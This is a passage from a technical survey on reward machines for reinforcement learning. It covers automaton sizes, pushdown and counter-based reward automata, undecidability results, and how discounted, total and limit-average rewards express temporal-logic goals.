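When the state records only the robot's position, the office grid has 108 states and 432 state-action pairs. Adding the state of the machine for the ten places raises this to 110,592 states and 442,368 pairs. A learner that keeps a separate table entry for each pair has to estimate every entry it can reach, however short the original formula was.

The ten-place machine combines ten two-state machines, one for each place, so a designer can store its state as ten bits without writing out all 1,024 states. A table still needs a separate entry for each combination of bits, and what is learned for one combination doesn't carry over to the others. A neural network that takes the ten bits as input may generalise from one combination to another.

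These sizes also affect planning time. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the worst-case time to solve a Markov decision process grows doubly exponentially with the length of LTLf reward formulas and singly exponentially with the length of past-time ones. The difference disappears when actions are deterministic and the task is only to reach a goal. A planner can then use the nondeterministic automaton, because the plan determines the whole trace in advance and the planner can select the correct transitions. For "the last label set has occurred before", it would use the automaton with 18 states instead of the machine with 65,536.

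### Measured automaton sizes

Cichoń and colleagues compared the automata produced by two translators, LTL2BA and Spot, with the smallest possible ones. For two ordered lists of two events each, the minimum is 9 states, while LTL2BA produced 12 and Spot 15. For two lists of three events each, the minimum is 16, while LTL2BA produced 25 and Spot 31. On three other families of formulas, both tools produced the smallest possible automaton whenever they finished.

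A small automaton can take a long time to compute. For "visit each of 18 places infinitely often", Spot took about 20 minutes to produce an automaton with 19 states, and it crashed on 19 places. Translation time can also differ greatly between equivalent formulas. LTL2BA took 0.11 seconds to translate "p holds 19 times in a row at some point, and so does q" when each "next" was nested inside the previous one, but almost 15 hours when the formula listed the steps separately. Spot took about 4 seconds for either version. These timings come from old versions of both tools, on a server with 2 GB of memory, so they are a poor guide to current performance.

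*DeepDFA* (2026) says that automata for LTLf formulas are often quite small in practice, though this is a general remark, not a measurement. The omega-regular reward machines that Hahn and colleagues tested were also small, even when combined with their environments. The doubly exponential examples compare many labels at two distant points in a trace, which delivery and patrol tasks rarely require. A designer is more likely to encounter the single exponential growth in the ten-places example, since running a list of errands in any order is a common robot task.

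## Tasks that no finite automaton expresses

Some everyday instructions cannot be expressed by any reward machine, however many states the designer allows. Two examples are "deliver as many parcels as you collected" and "return by the way you came".

### Why these tasks need unbounded memory

A reward machine must be in different states after two traces if the same continuation would earn different rewards after each. Suppose the robot collects parcels, then delivers them one at a time, and earns 1 on returning to base if it delivered as many as it collected. Delivering three parcels and returning to base earns 1 after three pick-ups but 0 after four, so the machine needs a different state for each case. The same argument applies to any two different numbers of pick-ups, so the machine would need infinitely many states.

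In the second task, the robot moves up, down, left or right through a maze until it finds a treasure, and then must retrace its steps. Different outward paths require different return paths. There are 4ᵐ paths of m moves, so the machine would need at least 4ᵐ states for every m.

The path task needs memory that grows faster than the parcel task's. Tracking up to n parcels takes n + 1 distinct memory states, which a counter can supply, while remembering paths of n moves takes 4ⁿ. Toro Icarte and colleagues had already suggested combining reward machines with context-free and context-sensitive grammars, the next two levels above regular languages in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the grammars that generate them.

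### A reward machine with a stack

A stack is a list that a machine can read and change only at the top. Varricchione and colleagues define a pushdown reward machine as a tuple (U, u₀, F, Σ, Γ, Z, δᵤ, δᵣ). U, u₀ and F are the same as in an ordinary reward machine, Σ is the input alphabet, Γ is the set of stack symbols, and Z is the symbol on the stack at the start. Given a state, an input letter and the top symbol, δᵤ returns the next state and a string that replaces the top symbol, and δᵣ returns the reward. The machine can make silent transitions, which read no input, but at most one transition is ever available. It can therefore reward exactly the behaviour that deterministic context-free languages describe.

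This grammar generates the correct traces for the maze:

S → P x

P → u P d | d P u | l P r | r P l | t

The letters u, d, l and r are the four moves, t is the treasure and x is the exit. A derivation starts from S and replaces capitals until none are left. Each rule for P that adds an outward move on the left also adds the opposite move on the right. If the robot goes up, up and right, the derivation is

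S → P x → u P d x → u u P d d x → u u r P l d d x → u u r t l d d x

The machine pushes each outward move onto the stack. After the agent reaches the treasure, the machine pops one symbol per move and marks the task as failed if the move is not the opposite of the one popped. It needs only four states, however long the path is. The parcel task is simpler because it needs only one kind of stack symbol, which the machine pushes at each pick-up and pops at each delivery.

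The treasure marks where the way back begins. In *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) study a task without such a marker. On a 3 × 3 grid, the agent must reach the centre by a sequence of moves that has even length and reads the same in both directions. No deterministic machine with one stack can recognise these sequences, because it can't identify the middle until after passing it. Their automaton is nondeterministic, and the agent marks the middle with a special action. This works because the agent chooses the sequence, so it can decide where the middle will be.

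### How much of the stack the agent has to see

A full-stack policy chooses actions based on the environment state, the machine state and the entire stack. Suppose an episode has n steps, each transition pushes at most m symbols, and at most e silent transitions in a row push anything. The stack then holds at most nm(e + 1) symbols. Varricchione and colleagues show that the policy table grows by a factor of up to O(|Γ|^(nm(e+1))) when there are |Γ| ≥ 2 kinds of stack symbol. With one kind, the factor is only O(nm(e + 1)). In the maze, there are 4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4²⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² possible stacks of up to 20 outward moves.

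A top-k policy depends only on the top k symbols of the stack. Its table grows by a factor of O(|Γ|ᵏ), where Γ is the set of stack symbols, or O(k) if there is only one kind of symbol. This factor doesn't depend on the episode's length. For k = 1, the maze has five cases: one for each of the four moves and one for the empty stack.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best top-k policy is as good as the best full-stack policy if states that differ only below the top k symbols always have the same value and the same optimal actions. A designer can check this with value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the possible next states. The stack makes the number of states infinite, so in practice the designer has to cap the stack's height, for example at the episode length.

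The requirement of equal values is stricter than necessary, and the paper's own maze example violates it. With γ below 1, a robot with three moves left on its way back has a higher value than one in the same cell with five moves left, even if both stacks have the same top symbol. But the top symbol alone determines the right move. It is enough for all states that agree on the top k symbols to share at least one optimal action, because a policy that always takes the shared action is optimal everywhere. If they share none, every top-k policy is suboptimal in at least one of them.

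A robot that starts at the entrance often doesn't need to see the stack. If its moves never slip, it can choose a shortest route to the treasure in advance. This route visits each cell at most once, so the robot can follow it out and back with a policy that depends only on the current cell and whether it has found the treasure. The reward needs unbounded memory because it must be correct for every possible path, including those an optimal robot never takes.

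In other tasks the agent needs to see below the top of the stack. Varricchione and colleagues built an example in which the stack starts with one to five paint stains and a request for i units of soap carries a penalty of i/(i + 1). Requesting five units at once gives a penalty of 0.83, while requesting them one at a time gives a total of 2.5, so the agent should ask for exactly as many units as there are stains in a single request. An agent that sees only the top symbol can't tell one stain from five. They trained five agents that saw between one and five symbols. The agents did better the more symbols they saw, and only the one that saw all five behaved optimally.

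### Counters instead of a stack

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds k counters to a reward machine, each holding a non-negative integer. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the input and which counters are zero, and it adds a fixed integer, possibly negative, to each counter. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A. The automaton for this task needs one counter and two non-terminal states. It adds 1 for each A, switches state at B, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero.

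A single counter is less expressive than a stack. Varricchione and colleagues convert any one-counter automaton that pays constant rewards into a pushdown reward machine. The stack has a marker at the bottom and, above it, one copy of the same symbol for each unit of the counter, so the counter is zero when the marker is on top. The reverse translation fails for the maze. A counter can grow only by a bounded amount per step, so the number of values it can have after n steps is at most proportional to n, which is too few to represent 4ⁿ different paths.

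With two or more counters, the automaton can simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, so it can store a path as a number whose base-4 digits are the moves. But the move at step i can increase this number by as much as 3 × 4ⁱ, and each transition adds only a constant, so one step of the robot can require exponentially many silent transitions. Without silent transitions, no fixed number of counters can store every path. If no transition adds more than c to a counter, k counters have at most (cn + 1)ᵏ combinations of values after n steps, which is eventually fewer than the 4ⁿ possible paths. Bester and colleagues keep their learning table finite by capping each counter at the episode length times the largest increment, and this cap is also correct only without silent transitions.

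They say that their automata can model rewards in "any formal language", by which they mean any recursively enumerable language. For such a language, a program can confirm every member but may run forever on a non-member. The reward must be computed before the robot's next step, so a usable automaton must finish on every input, which restricts it to languages for which some program always answers yes or no.

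Several counters can also express tasks that one stack cannot. In an office task from the same paper, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each, and delivers everything. One stack can check that the coffees match the letters in number, but doing so empties the stack before the deliveries begin. Bester and colleagues use two counters and three non-terminal states, however many letters there are.

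### Experiments with stacks and counters

Varricchione and colleagues compared the two kinds of machine on a maze in three sizes. They used Q-learning to train one agent that saw only the top stack symbol and another that saw the whole stack. Two other agents used a counting reward automaton, one trained with Q-learning and the other with a "counterfactual" variant that also updates the Q-table for every other configuration the automaton could have been in.

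| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| top stack symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| whole stack | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, counterfactual | failed | failed | failed |

Episodes also ended at a wall-clock time limit, which the counter agents probably hit because each step took so many silent transitions. Their failures therefore reflect slow simulation as well as the difficulty of learning the task. On the letter task, where one counter is enough, the counterfactual agent and the top-symbol agent succeeded, and the other two lagged behind.

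Another experiment used a continuous world with moving balls. The agent touches eight numbered balls, and for each one the machine pushes "odd" or "even" onto its stack. The agent then has to touch one of two further balls, according to the symbol on top of the stack, until the stack is empty. With the machine, a standard deep learning algorithm succeeded almost at once. Without it, the algorithm did much worse, even with a recurrent network that can store information about the past. But a stack of at most eight symbols, each "odd" or "even", has only 511 possible contents, so an ordinary reward machine could express this task too.

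The stack's clearest practical benefit was in a delivery task, where agents trained on four deliveries per episode were tested on eight. Agents that used a hierarchical method, with separate policies for subtasks, eventually completed the longer task consistently.

### Which questions become undecidable

Each transition of these machines is easy to compute, but some general questions about the machines are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

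The halting problem can be reduced to questions about the rewards of two-counter automata. For any computer program, there is a two-counter automaton that simulates it, executing one instruction per step of the robot and ignoring the labels. The automaton gives a reward of 1 when the program halts and 0 at every other step, so it can give a nonzero reward exactly if the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program halts, so no algorithm decides whether a given two-counter automaton can ever give a nonzero reward. Nor can any algorithm decide whether two such automata always give the same rewards, because the program never halts exactly if the automaton simulating it is equivalent to one that always gives 0.

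Finding an optimal policy is undecidable too, even with discounting. Suppose the program answers "yes" or "no" if it halts. The robot picks one of the answers at the first step, and the automaton gives a reward of 1 if the program later halts with that answer. If an algorithm always found an optimal policy, that policy would pick the correct answer for every program that halts. But a program could run the algorithm on its own automaton, see which answer the policy picks, and give the other one, which contradicts the policy being optimal.

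Near-optimal policies remain computable when the discount factor γ is below 1. If no reward exceeds r in absolute value, the rewards after step n contribute at most γⁿr/(1 − γ) in absolute value. With γ = 0.95 and r = 1, a planner that looks 200 steps ahead ignores rewards that total less than 0.001 in absolute value. This assumes that the automaton finishes its silent transitions at every step.

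More questions remain decidable for machines with one stack. An algorithm can decide whether a pushdown machine ever gives a reward, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata. But it is undecidable whether two such machines can both give a reward on the same trace. The proof uses traces that list the instructions a two-counter program executes. One machine gives a reward at the end if the list is correct for the first counter, and the other does the same for the second counter. Both machines give a reward on some common trace exactly when the program halts.

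| Machine | Can it ever pay? | Do two always pay the same? | Can two pay on the same trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward machine | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| one counter or one stack | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| two or more counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Designers can combine tasks by merging several ordinary reward machines into one, but they can't always do this with pushdown machines. Two pushdown machines running side by side have two stacks, which a single stack can't replace in general.

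Hahn and colleagues study recursive Markov decision processes, in which parts of the environment call one another like procedures and a stack tracks the pending calls. They prove that no algorithm can decide whether some policy earns more than a given amount, although the best value can be approximated when rewards are discounted. They mention context-free reward machines as an application. Varricchione and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out the formal connection between these processes and their own machines, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to those machines.

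### A temporal logic for nested calls

Restricting when the stack may change restores decidability. In *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan label each position of an infinite trace as a call, a return or an internal step. Their logic, CaRet, extends LTL with an operator Xₐ ("abstract next") that moves from a call to its matching return, and with operators that move back through the calls still pending. They designed it for programs with procedures, where G((call ∧ p) → Xₐ q) means that whenever p holds at a call, the call returns and q holds at that return.

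The maze task fits this pattern if outward moves count as calls and moves back as returns. The formula G((call ∧ up) → Xₐ down), with similar clauses for the other three directions, requires each outward move's matching return to go in the opposite direction.

In CaRet, the labels alone determine when the stack grows or shrinks, so the formula's stack and the system's stack always grow and shrink together and can be combined into one. Checking whether every trace of a recursive program satisfies a CaRet formula takes time polynomial in the size of the program and exponential in the length of the formula, as for LTL. Adding a "within" operator, which evaluates a formula on part of the trace, lets CaRet express everything that first-order logic can on nested traces, according to *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words* (2007).

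### Logics and monitors that handle data

Other extensions let formulas refer to numbers and other data. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) replaces LTLf's labels with first-order formulas about, for example, arithmetic. Formulas can also compare a variable's value now with its value at the next step. This lets them describe a two-counter program, which has instructions such as "x increases by 1 at the next step", so it is undecidable whether any trace satisfies a given formula. A search will find a satisfying trace if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) prove in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* that the question becomes decidable for formulas that meet a condition called finite memory.

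*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic for rewards but removes comparisons between steps. A formula can still require the robot to be within distance r of a shelf, holding item H123 with a weight below 10. A solver checks such conditions at each step and turns each one into an ordinary label, so the rest of the formula is plain LTLf and has a finite automaton. The designer no longer has to program the labelling function by hand, but the reward still has only the automaton's finite memory. It therefore cannot express "each parcel is heavier than the last" if weights can take infinitely many values.

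In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) build rewards from a language for monitoring software, in which a specification can store values and use them later. For example, it can require a robot that has moved north some distance to move the same distance south next. A specification can also keep a count that goes up with each event A and down with each event B, which is enough to check that the two occur equally often.

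In their experiment, a letter on the grid shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must later visit another letter N times. Their agent learned the task for every N, but the counting reward automata failed for N above 3 because the authors had defined inputs only for numbers up to 3. Since N never exceeds 10, an ordinary reward machine could also express the task, so the experiment mainly tests how easily a designer can specify it.

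A counting reward automaton can choose between two continuations according to whether A occurred at least M times, using one counter and a fixed number of states. It sets the counter to M at the start, subtracts 1 for each A until the counter reaches zero, and then tests for zero. Donnelly and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that this choice needs about M branches. They leave open exactly which languages their monitors can express and which questions about those monitors are decidable. If a definition can carry two numbers and test each for zero, the halting argument applies to these monitors too.

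### If every episode has a fixed length

One objection to these limits is that real robots don't run forever, and every task with a fixed maximum length is regular. This is often convincing for counting tasks. A robot with room for 20 parcels never needs to count past 20, so a small reward machine can check its deliveries. Hahn and colleagues describe a robot that must reach a target without draining its battery, where each step uses one unit of charge and each step at a charging station adds one. No regular reward machine can express this task if the charge has no upper limit, but a battery with 100 units has only 101 levels, which a reward machine can track.

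The objection is much weaker for "return by the way you came". An episode of 40 moves allows 20 moves out and 20 back. After 20 outward moves, a reward machine has to distinguish more than a trillion paths, and each further outward move multiplies this number by four. Walls reduce the number of possible paths, but a reward machine that relies on this reduction fits only that maze. The pushdown machine has the same four states in every maze.

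A designer who relies on a fixed length also has to build a new machine whenever the length changes. Bester and colleagues used a program to generate a reward machine for each maximum number of letters in their office task. These machines grew with that number and were hard to check for errors, while the counting automaton stayed the same.

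## Discounted, total and limit-average reward on temporal goals

A reward machine determines what the robot earns at each step, but the designer also has to choose how to combine these rewards over a run that may never end. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the three usual choices for the value of a policy are:

- **Discounted reward:** E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ below 1.
- **Total reward:** E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …].
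- **Limit-average reward:** the limit of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(N−1)] / N as N grows. If the averages don't settle, authors usually take the lower limit, the smallest value that they keep coming back to.

Suppose a robot earns 1 at every tenth step, starting at t = 0. With γ = 0.99 its discounted reward is 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5, its total reward is infinite and its limit-average reward is 0.1. If it stops earning after a million steps, its discounted reward hardly changes, its total reward is 100,000 and its limit-average reward is 0.

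### A discount trades success against speed

As the shortcut past the vases showed, a discounted reward can favour a fast, risky plan over a slow, certain one. To see how this depends on γ, suppose the goal is F office and the robot earns 1 when it first reaches the office. Plan A gets there at t = 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise never. Plan B always gets there, at t = 12. With γ = 0.99, plan A has the higher value:

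A: 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.891

B: 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

A higher γ only moves the problem to longer delays:

| γ | Shortest delay for plan B at which plan A has the higher value |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 steps |
| 0.999 | 107 steps |
| 0.9999 | 1,055 steps |

A discount of 0.99 has the same effect on a policy's value as a 1% chance, after each step, that the run ends and the robot earns nothing more. Plan B faces this risk twelve times, which lowers its value more than the 10% chance of failure lowers plan A's.

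Discounting can also distort safety goals. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 the first time it breaks something. One plan breaks a vase at t = 1 with probability 0.1 and breaks nothing after that. Another plan always breaks a vase at t = 231. With γ = 0.99, their values are −0.099 and about −0.098, so the second plan ranks higher even though it violates G ¬damage on every run.

### Why a discounted value cannot jump

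Suppose the robot waits for a lift to the office, and at each step the lift comes with probability q. If q is above 0, however small, the lift eventually comes with probability 1. If q is 0, it never comes. The probability of F office therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q is above 0. The discounted value of waiting is

qγ / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50 for q = 0.01 and 0.09 for q = 0.001, and it approaches 0 as q does.

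A change in the policy can cause the same jump. Suppose the robot stands next to the office and goes in with probability q at each step. The formula F office ranks all policies with q above 0 equally, and all of them above the policy with q = 0. No discounted reward can produce this ranking. The discounted value changes continuously with the policy, so if it is the same for every q above 0, it must also be the same at q = 0. Subramani and colleagues use this argument to show that LTL can express policy orderings that discounted Markov rewards and discounted reward machines cannot. The argument holds within a single environment, even if the designer knows all its transition probabilities.

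The discounted value is continuous because late rewards contribute little to it. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value and γ = 0.99, everything after the first 1,000 steps contributes less than 0.005, and a small enough change to the policy hardly affects what happens in those 1,000 steps. The same holds for a reward machine, whose rewards are bounded because there are only finitely many of them.

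### One reward for all transition probabilities

A designer may only need the reward's optimal policies to be right, not its ranking of all policies. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that every policy that is optimal for the reward also be optimal for the formula. But the same reward must achieve this for all transition probabilities, since the designer of a learning agent usually doesn't know them.

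They prove that even "eventually reach the goal" has no such discounted reward. Their counterexample has four states and two actions. For every reward machine and every γ below 1, some choice of transition probabilities makes a policy optimal for the reward but not for the goal. With a robot that can either take the stairs to the office or wait for the lift, the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the stairs always lead to the office and the lift never comes. The reward must then give the stairs a strictly higher value than waiting. Call the difference ε.
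2. Let the lift come with a tiny probability q at each step. If q is small enough, the value of waiting changes by less than ε/3.
3. Let the stairs fail with a tiny probability. If it is small enough, their value also changes by less than ε/3.
4. The stairs still have the higher value, but waiting now gets the robot to the office with probability 1 and the stairs do not.

The proof doesn't require the machine to have finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues state the result for rewards between 0 and 1, and some bound is necessary. Without one, a reward of γ⁻ᵗ for first reaching the office at step t would cancel the discount, and the value of each policy would be its probability of success. A reward machine can't give this reward, because it would need infinitely many different reward values. With a deadline of 500 steps, it could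 do so by counting the steps, and the largest reward for γ = 0.99 would be about 152.

The usual reply to the theorem is that a γ close enough to 1 works in any one known environment. This is true for reaching a goal in a finite environment, because there are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies. Let d be the gap between the highest probability of success and the next highest, and let M be the average arrival time of a policy with the highest probability, counting failed runs as 0. Arriving at step t instead of step 0 lowers the reward by 1 − γᵗ, which is at most t(1 − γ), so discounting lowers this policy's value by at most M(1 − γ). Any γ above 1 − d/M therefore gives it a higher value than every policy with a lower probability of success. For plans A and B, d = 0.1 and M = 12, so any γ above 0.992 is enough.

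This doesn't contradict the theorem, because d and M depend on the transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know these probabilities can't tell whether a given γ is high enough. Choosing an extremely high γ has a drawback, since learning algorithms become slow and unstable as γ approaches 1, according to Kazemi and colleagues.

### Total reward and obligation properties

Total reward doesn't penalise delay. If the robot earns 1 when it first reaches the office and 0 at every other step, its expected total reward equals the probability of F office. Plan A is worth 0.9 and plan B is worth 1. For G ¬damage, a reward of −1 for the first breakage gives a total of 0 on safe runs and −1 on all others. Both rewards rank all policies correctly in every environment, and computing them requires only enough memory to recognise the first time the event occurs.

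The same method works for every obligation property in Manna and Pnueli's classification, such as G ¬damage ∨ F base. The reward machine tracks whether the formula would be true if neither damage nor base ever occurred again. This can change at most twice, from true to false if damage occurs before any visit to the base, and back to true at the first visit. The machine gives a reward of −1 for the first change and +1 for the second, so the total is 0 if the formula is true and −1 if it is false. Other obligation properties may allow more changes, but each has an automaton that limits the number of changes.

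Total reward can't express any other property in this way. Suppose a reward totals 1 on every trace that satisfies some property and 0 on every other trace. A trace then satisfies the property exactly when the sum so far is above ½ at infinitely many steps, so the property is a recurrence property. Equivalently, the sum is above ½ at all but finitely many steps, so the property is also a persistence property. Only obligation properties belong to both classes.

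This excludes G F base and F G base. For G F base, a designer could instead allow an infinite total and give a reward of 1 for every visit to the base. The total is then infinite on exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. But a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 0.01 also has an infinite expected total, the same as a policy that always satisfies it, so the two can't be ranked by expected total.

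### Rewards for visits that must never end

Discounting the reward for each visit makes the values finite, but it introduces a preference for frequent visits. Suppose plan C takes the robot through a dangerous passage to its base. With probability 0.5 the robot gets through and stays at the base for ever, and otherwise it breaks down. Plan D never fails and brings the robot to its base at every tenth step. If the first visit comes at t = 0 under both plans, their values are

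C: 0.5 / (1 − γ)

D: 1 / (1 − γ¹⁰)

With γ = 0.99, plan C has a value of 50 and plan D about 10.5. Plan C has the higher value for every γ above 0.501, so raising γ doesn't help. Several published methods give a fixed reward at each accepting state of a Büchi automaton, and Alur and colleagues note that this doesn't always lead to an optimal policy.

In 2019, Hahn, Perez and others proposed a reduction that limits the total reward from all the visits. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the reduction runs the environment alongside a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the goal and adds an extra end state. Whenever the automaton reaches an accepting state, the run moves to the end state at the next step with probability 1 − λ. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the end state, so maximising its expected total reward also maximises its probability of getting there. A run with k accepting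 visits reaches the end state with probability 1 − λᵏ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. Under this reduction, plan D is worth 1 and plan C is worth 0.5, however often each visits the base.

The reduction can still go wrong if a policy makes many visits and then stops. Suppose one robot visits its base ten times before its battery dies for good, and another visits forever with probability 0.6 but otherwise breaks down before its first visit. With λ = 0.9, the first robot is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 and the second is worth 0.6. With λ = 0.99, the first is worth about 0.10, so the second correctly ranks higher. Every λ above some threshold works in a given environment, but the threshold depends on the transition probabilities. In practice, people use a large default value.

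With λ close to 1, the agent rarely reaches the end state and so rarely sees a reward. A variant pays 1 − λ at every accepting visit and applies a discount of λ only at those steps. The k visits then earn

(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − λᵏ

which is the same value as before, without the long wait for a reward.

Bozkurt, Wang and others (2020) discount every step, but with two different factors. Accepting states pay 1 − γ₁ and have the discount γ₁, while all other states pay 0 and have a discount γ₂ between γ₁ and 1. A robot that visits its base every m steps, starting now, is worth

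(1 − γ₁) / (1 − γ₁γ₂ᵐ⁻¹)

This should be close to 1, since the robot satisfies G F base. For m = 20 and γ₁ = 0.99, it is about 0.84 if γ₂ = 0.9999 and 0.998 if γ₂ = 0.999999. So γ₂ must be much closer to 1 than γ₁, especially if visits are rare. As with λ, the method is correct once the factors are close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment.

Alur and colleagues show how to replace two discount factors with one. The agent uses γ₂ everywhere. In accepting states, the run also ends with probability 1 − γ₁/γ₂, which has the same effect as discounting by γ₁. Rewards in those states increase by a factor of γ₂/γ₁ to make up for the runs that end. A simulator can add these random endings without knowing the environment's transition probabilities.

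### Limit-average reward

Finite delays do not affect limit-average reward, and for simple goals it exactly equals the probability of success. For F office, a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the robot first reaches the office. For G ¬damage, it gives 1 at every step until the first breakage. Alur and colleagues prove that both translations are correct for any transition probabilities. The machine for G ¬damage ∨ F base can also be adapted, by giving 1 at each step where the answer is "yes" and 0 where it is "no".

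A reward of 1 per visit to the base fails here too, because it measures how often the robot visits. Plan C averages 0.5 and plan D averages 0.1. As γ approaches 1, (1 − γ) times each plan's discounted value approaches that plan's average.

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only labels can solve this problem for G F base in all environments. Such a machine must give a higher average reward when the robot is always at its base than when it is never there. Because the machine has finitely many states, a long absence puts it in a loop that gives only the lower average. If the robot's visits are rare enough, its overall average is close to this lower one, even though it satisfies the formula. A gamble on staying at the base for ever then has a higher expected average, if its probability of success is close enough to 1.

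Without a reward machine, limit-average reward can fail to express a temporal goal even in a known environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. Every correct policy makes one visit and then stays put forever, so its limit-average reward is the reward for staying put. A car that never goes to the station gets the same average, so a Markov reward can't make only the correct policies optimal.

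They also give an example where the goal, visiting either of two states infinitely often, doesn't depend on any finite beginning of a run. One action usually leads to the first target state, where the agent can stay for ever, but it may fail. The other action usually leaves the agent where it is, but occasionally takes it through the second target state. As these visits become rarer, the average reward under the second action approaches the reward for staying where it is, although the agent still satisfies the goal with probability 1. No Markov reward is right for all transition probabilities in this example.

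### A reward machine for every omega-regular goal

The main theorem of Le and colleagues is that for every omega-regular goal, there is a reward machine with limit-average reward that works whatever the transition probabilities are. Their machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels, unlike the machines in the negative result on G F base. The designer needs a new machine for each set of states, actions and labels, but doesn't have to know the probabilities.

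The construction is simpler if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are. Suppose a robot at the coffee machine can wait there or go to the office, and from the office it can only return to the machine. The goal is G F office.

1. Combine the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the goal.
2. Find the *end components*. These are sets of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay for ever and get from any state to any other. A component is accepting if visiting all its states infinitely often satisfies the goal. Coffee machine and office together form an accepting component.
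3. Reduce accepting components to simple ones, which have a single action in each state. Here the simple component is "go to the office, then return". This step is necessary because a robot could stay in the original component and wait at the coffee machine for ever.
4. Make a numbered list of simple components that covers every state belonging to one. If a state is in several of them, the one with the lowest number determines its action.
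5. Pay 1 at each step that starts in a listed state, as long as the agent has always taken the prescribed action in such states. After the first deviation, pay 0 for ever.

Each run then has a limit-average reward of either 0 or 1, and with probability 1 only runs that satisfy the goal get 1. A policy's value is therefore never higher than its probability of success. Any policy can be changed to follow the prescribed actions from the moment it reaches a listed state, and the changed policy's value is at least the original policy's probability of success. The highest value thus equals the highest probability of success, and every policy with that value is optimal for the goal.

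This reward may rank suboptimal policies incorrectly. If the robot waits at the coffee machine once after it has started receiving rewards, and then shuttles to the office and back forever, it satisfies G F office but has a value of 0, the same as a robot that never goes to the office. The theorem is therefore about finding an optimal policy, and this reward does not pass the ranking test.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to store every transition it has seen. It computes the components from these transitions and prescribes actions accordingly. It stops giving reward when the agent deviates from the prescribed actions, but starts again when it sees a new transition, since the earlier prescription may have relied on an incomplete set. There are only finitely many transitions, so the stored set eventually stops changing.

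The machine needs only one state more than the Rabin automaton when the transitions are known. When they are unknown, it has to record which ones have occurred, so its number of states can be exponential in the number of transitions. An office grid with 108 cells, four actions and a two-state automaton has 108 × 2 × 4 × 108 = 93,312 conceivable transitions. Most of these are impossible if the robot moves one cell at a time, so a designer with a floor plan can rule them out and avoid nearly all of the extra states.

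Under this translation, a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best also has a probability of satisfying the goal within ε of the best. Alur and colleagues prove that no reduction to discounted reward can give even a weaker version of this guarantee for all safety goals, if the reduction takes at most one step in the original environment for each step in the new one. A tiny change in the transition probabilities can completely change the best policy for a safety goal, while a policy that is optimal for a discounted reward stays nearly optimal after such a change.

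Le and colleagues still use discounting to find limit-average policies. They solve a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1 and the permitted error approaching 0. From some point on, every solution is optimal for the limit average, but the agent doesn't know when it has reached that point.

### Absolute liveness goals

A much smaller machine is enough for some goals if the robot can always recover from its mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues assume that the environment is *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. They also restrict the goal to absolute liveness properties, such as G F base and F G base. If a run satisfies such a property, it still does after any finite beginning is added. In LTL, these properties are the satisfiable formulas φ equivalent to F φ, which include F coffee but not G ¬damage.

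Their reward machine has the same states as a good-for-MDP Büchi automaton for the goal and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. The agent can also reset the automaton to its start state, for a penalty. The resets are needed because an early transition in the automaton can be irreversible. For "eventually always at the base, or eventually never at the base", one accepting state is for staying at the base and another is for staying away. Without a reset, the agent can't change from one to the other, even if the robot can freely leave the base and return. Average-reward learning algorithms such as differential Q-learning need a communicating problem to guarantee convergence, and the resets restore this property.

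The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. A policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state of the environment and the machine. If every stationary policy that keeps resetting does so at least once in 50 steps on average, a penalty of more than 50 is enough, because accepting transitions earn at most 1 per step. Kazemi and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty, every stationary policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the goal. The required penalty again depends on the unknown environment, although the machine itself does not.

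This machine counts accepting transitions, an approach that failed for plans C and D. It works here because no choice is irreversible in a communicating environment. Plan C risks permanent breakdown, but a robot that can always get back to its base can satisfy G F base with probability 1 after any setback. The best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness goal in such an environment is always 0 or 1, so the agent never has to weigh a higher chance of success against more frequent visits.

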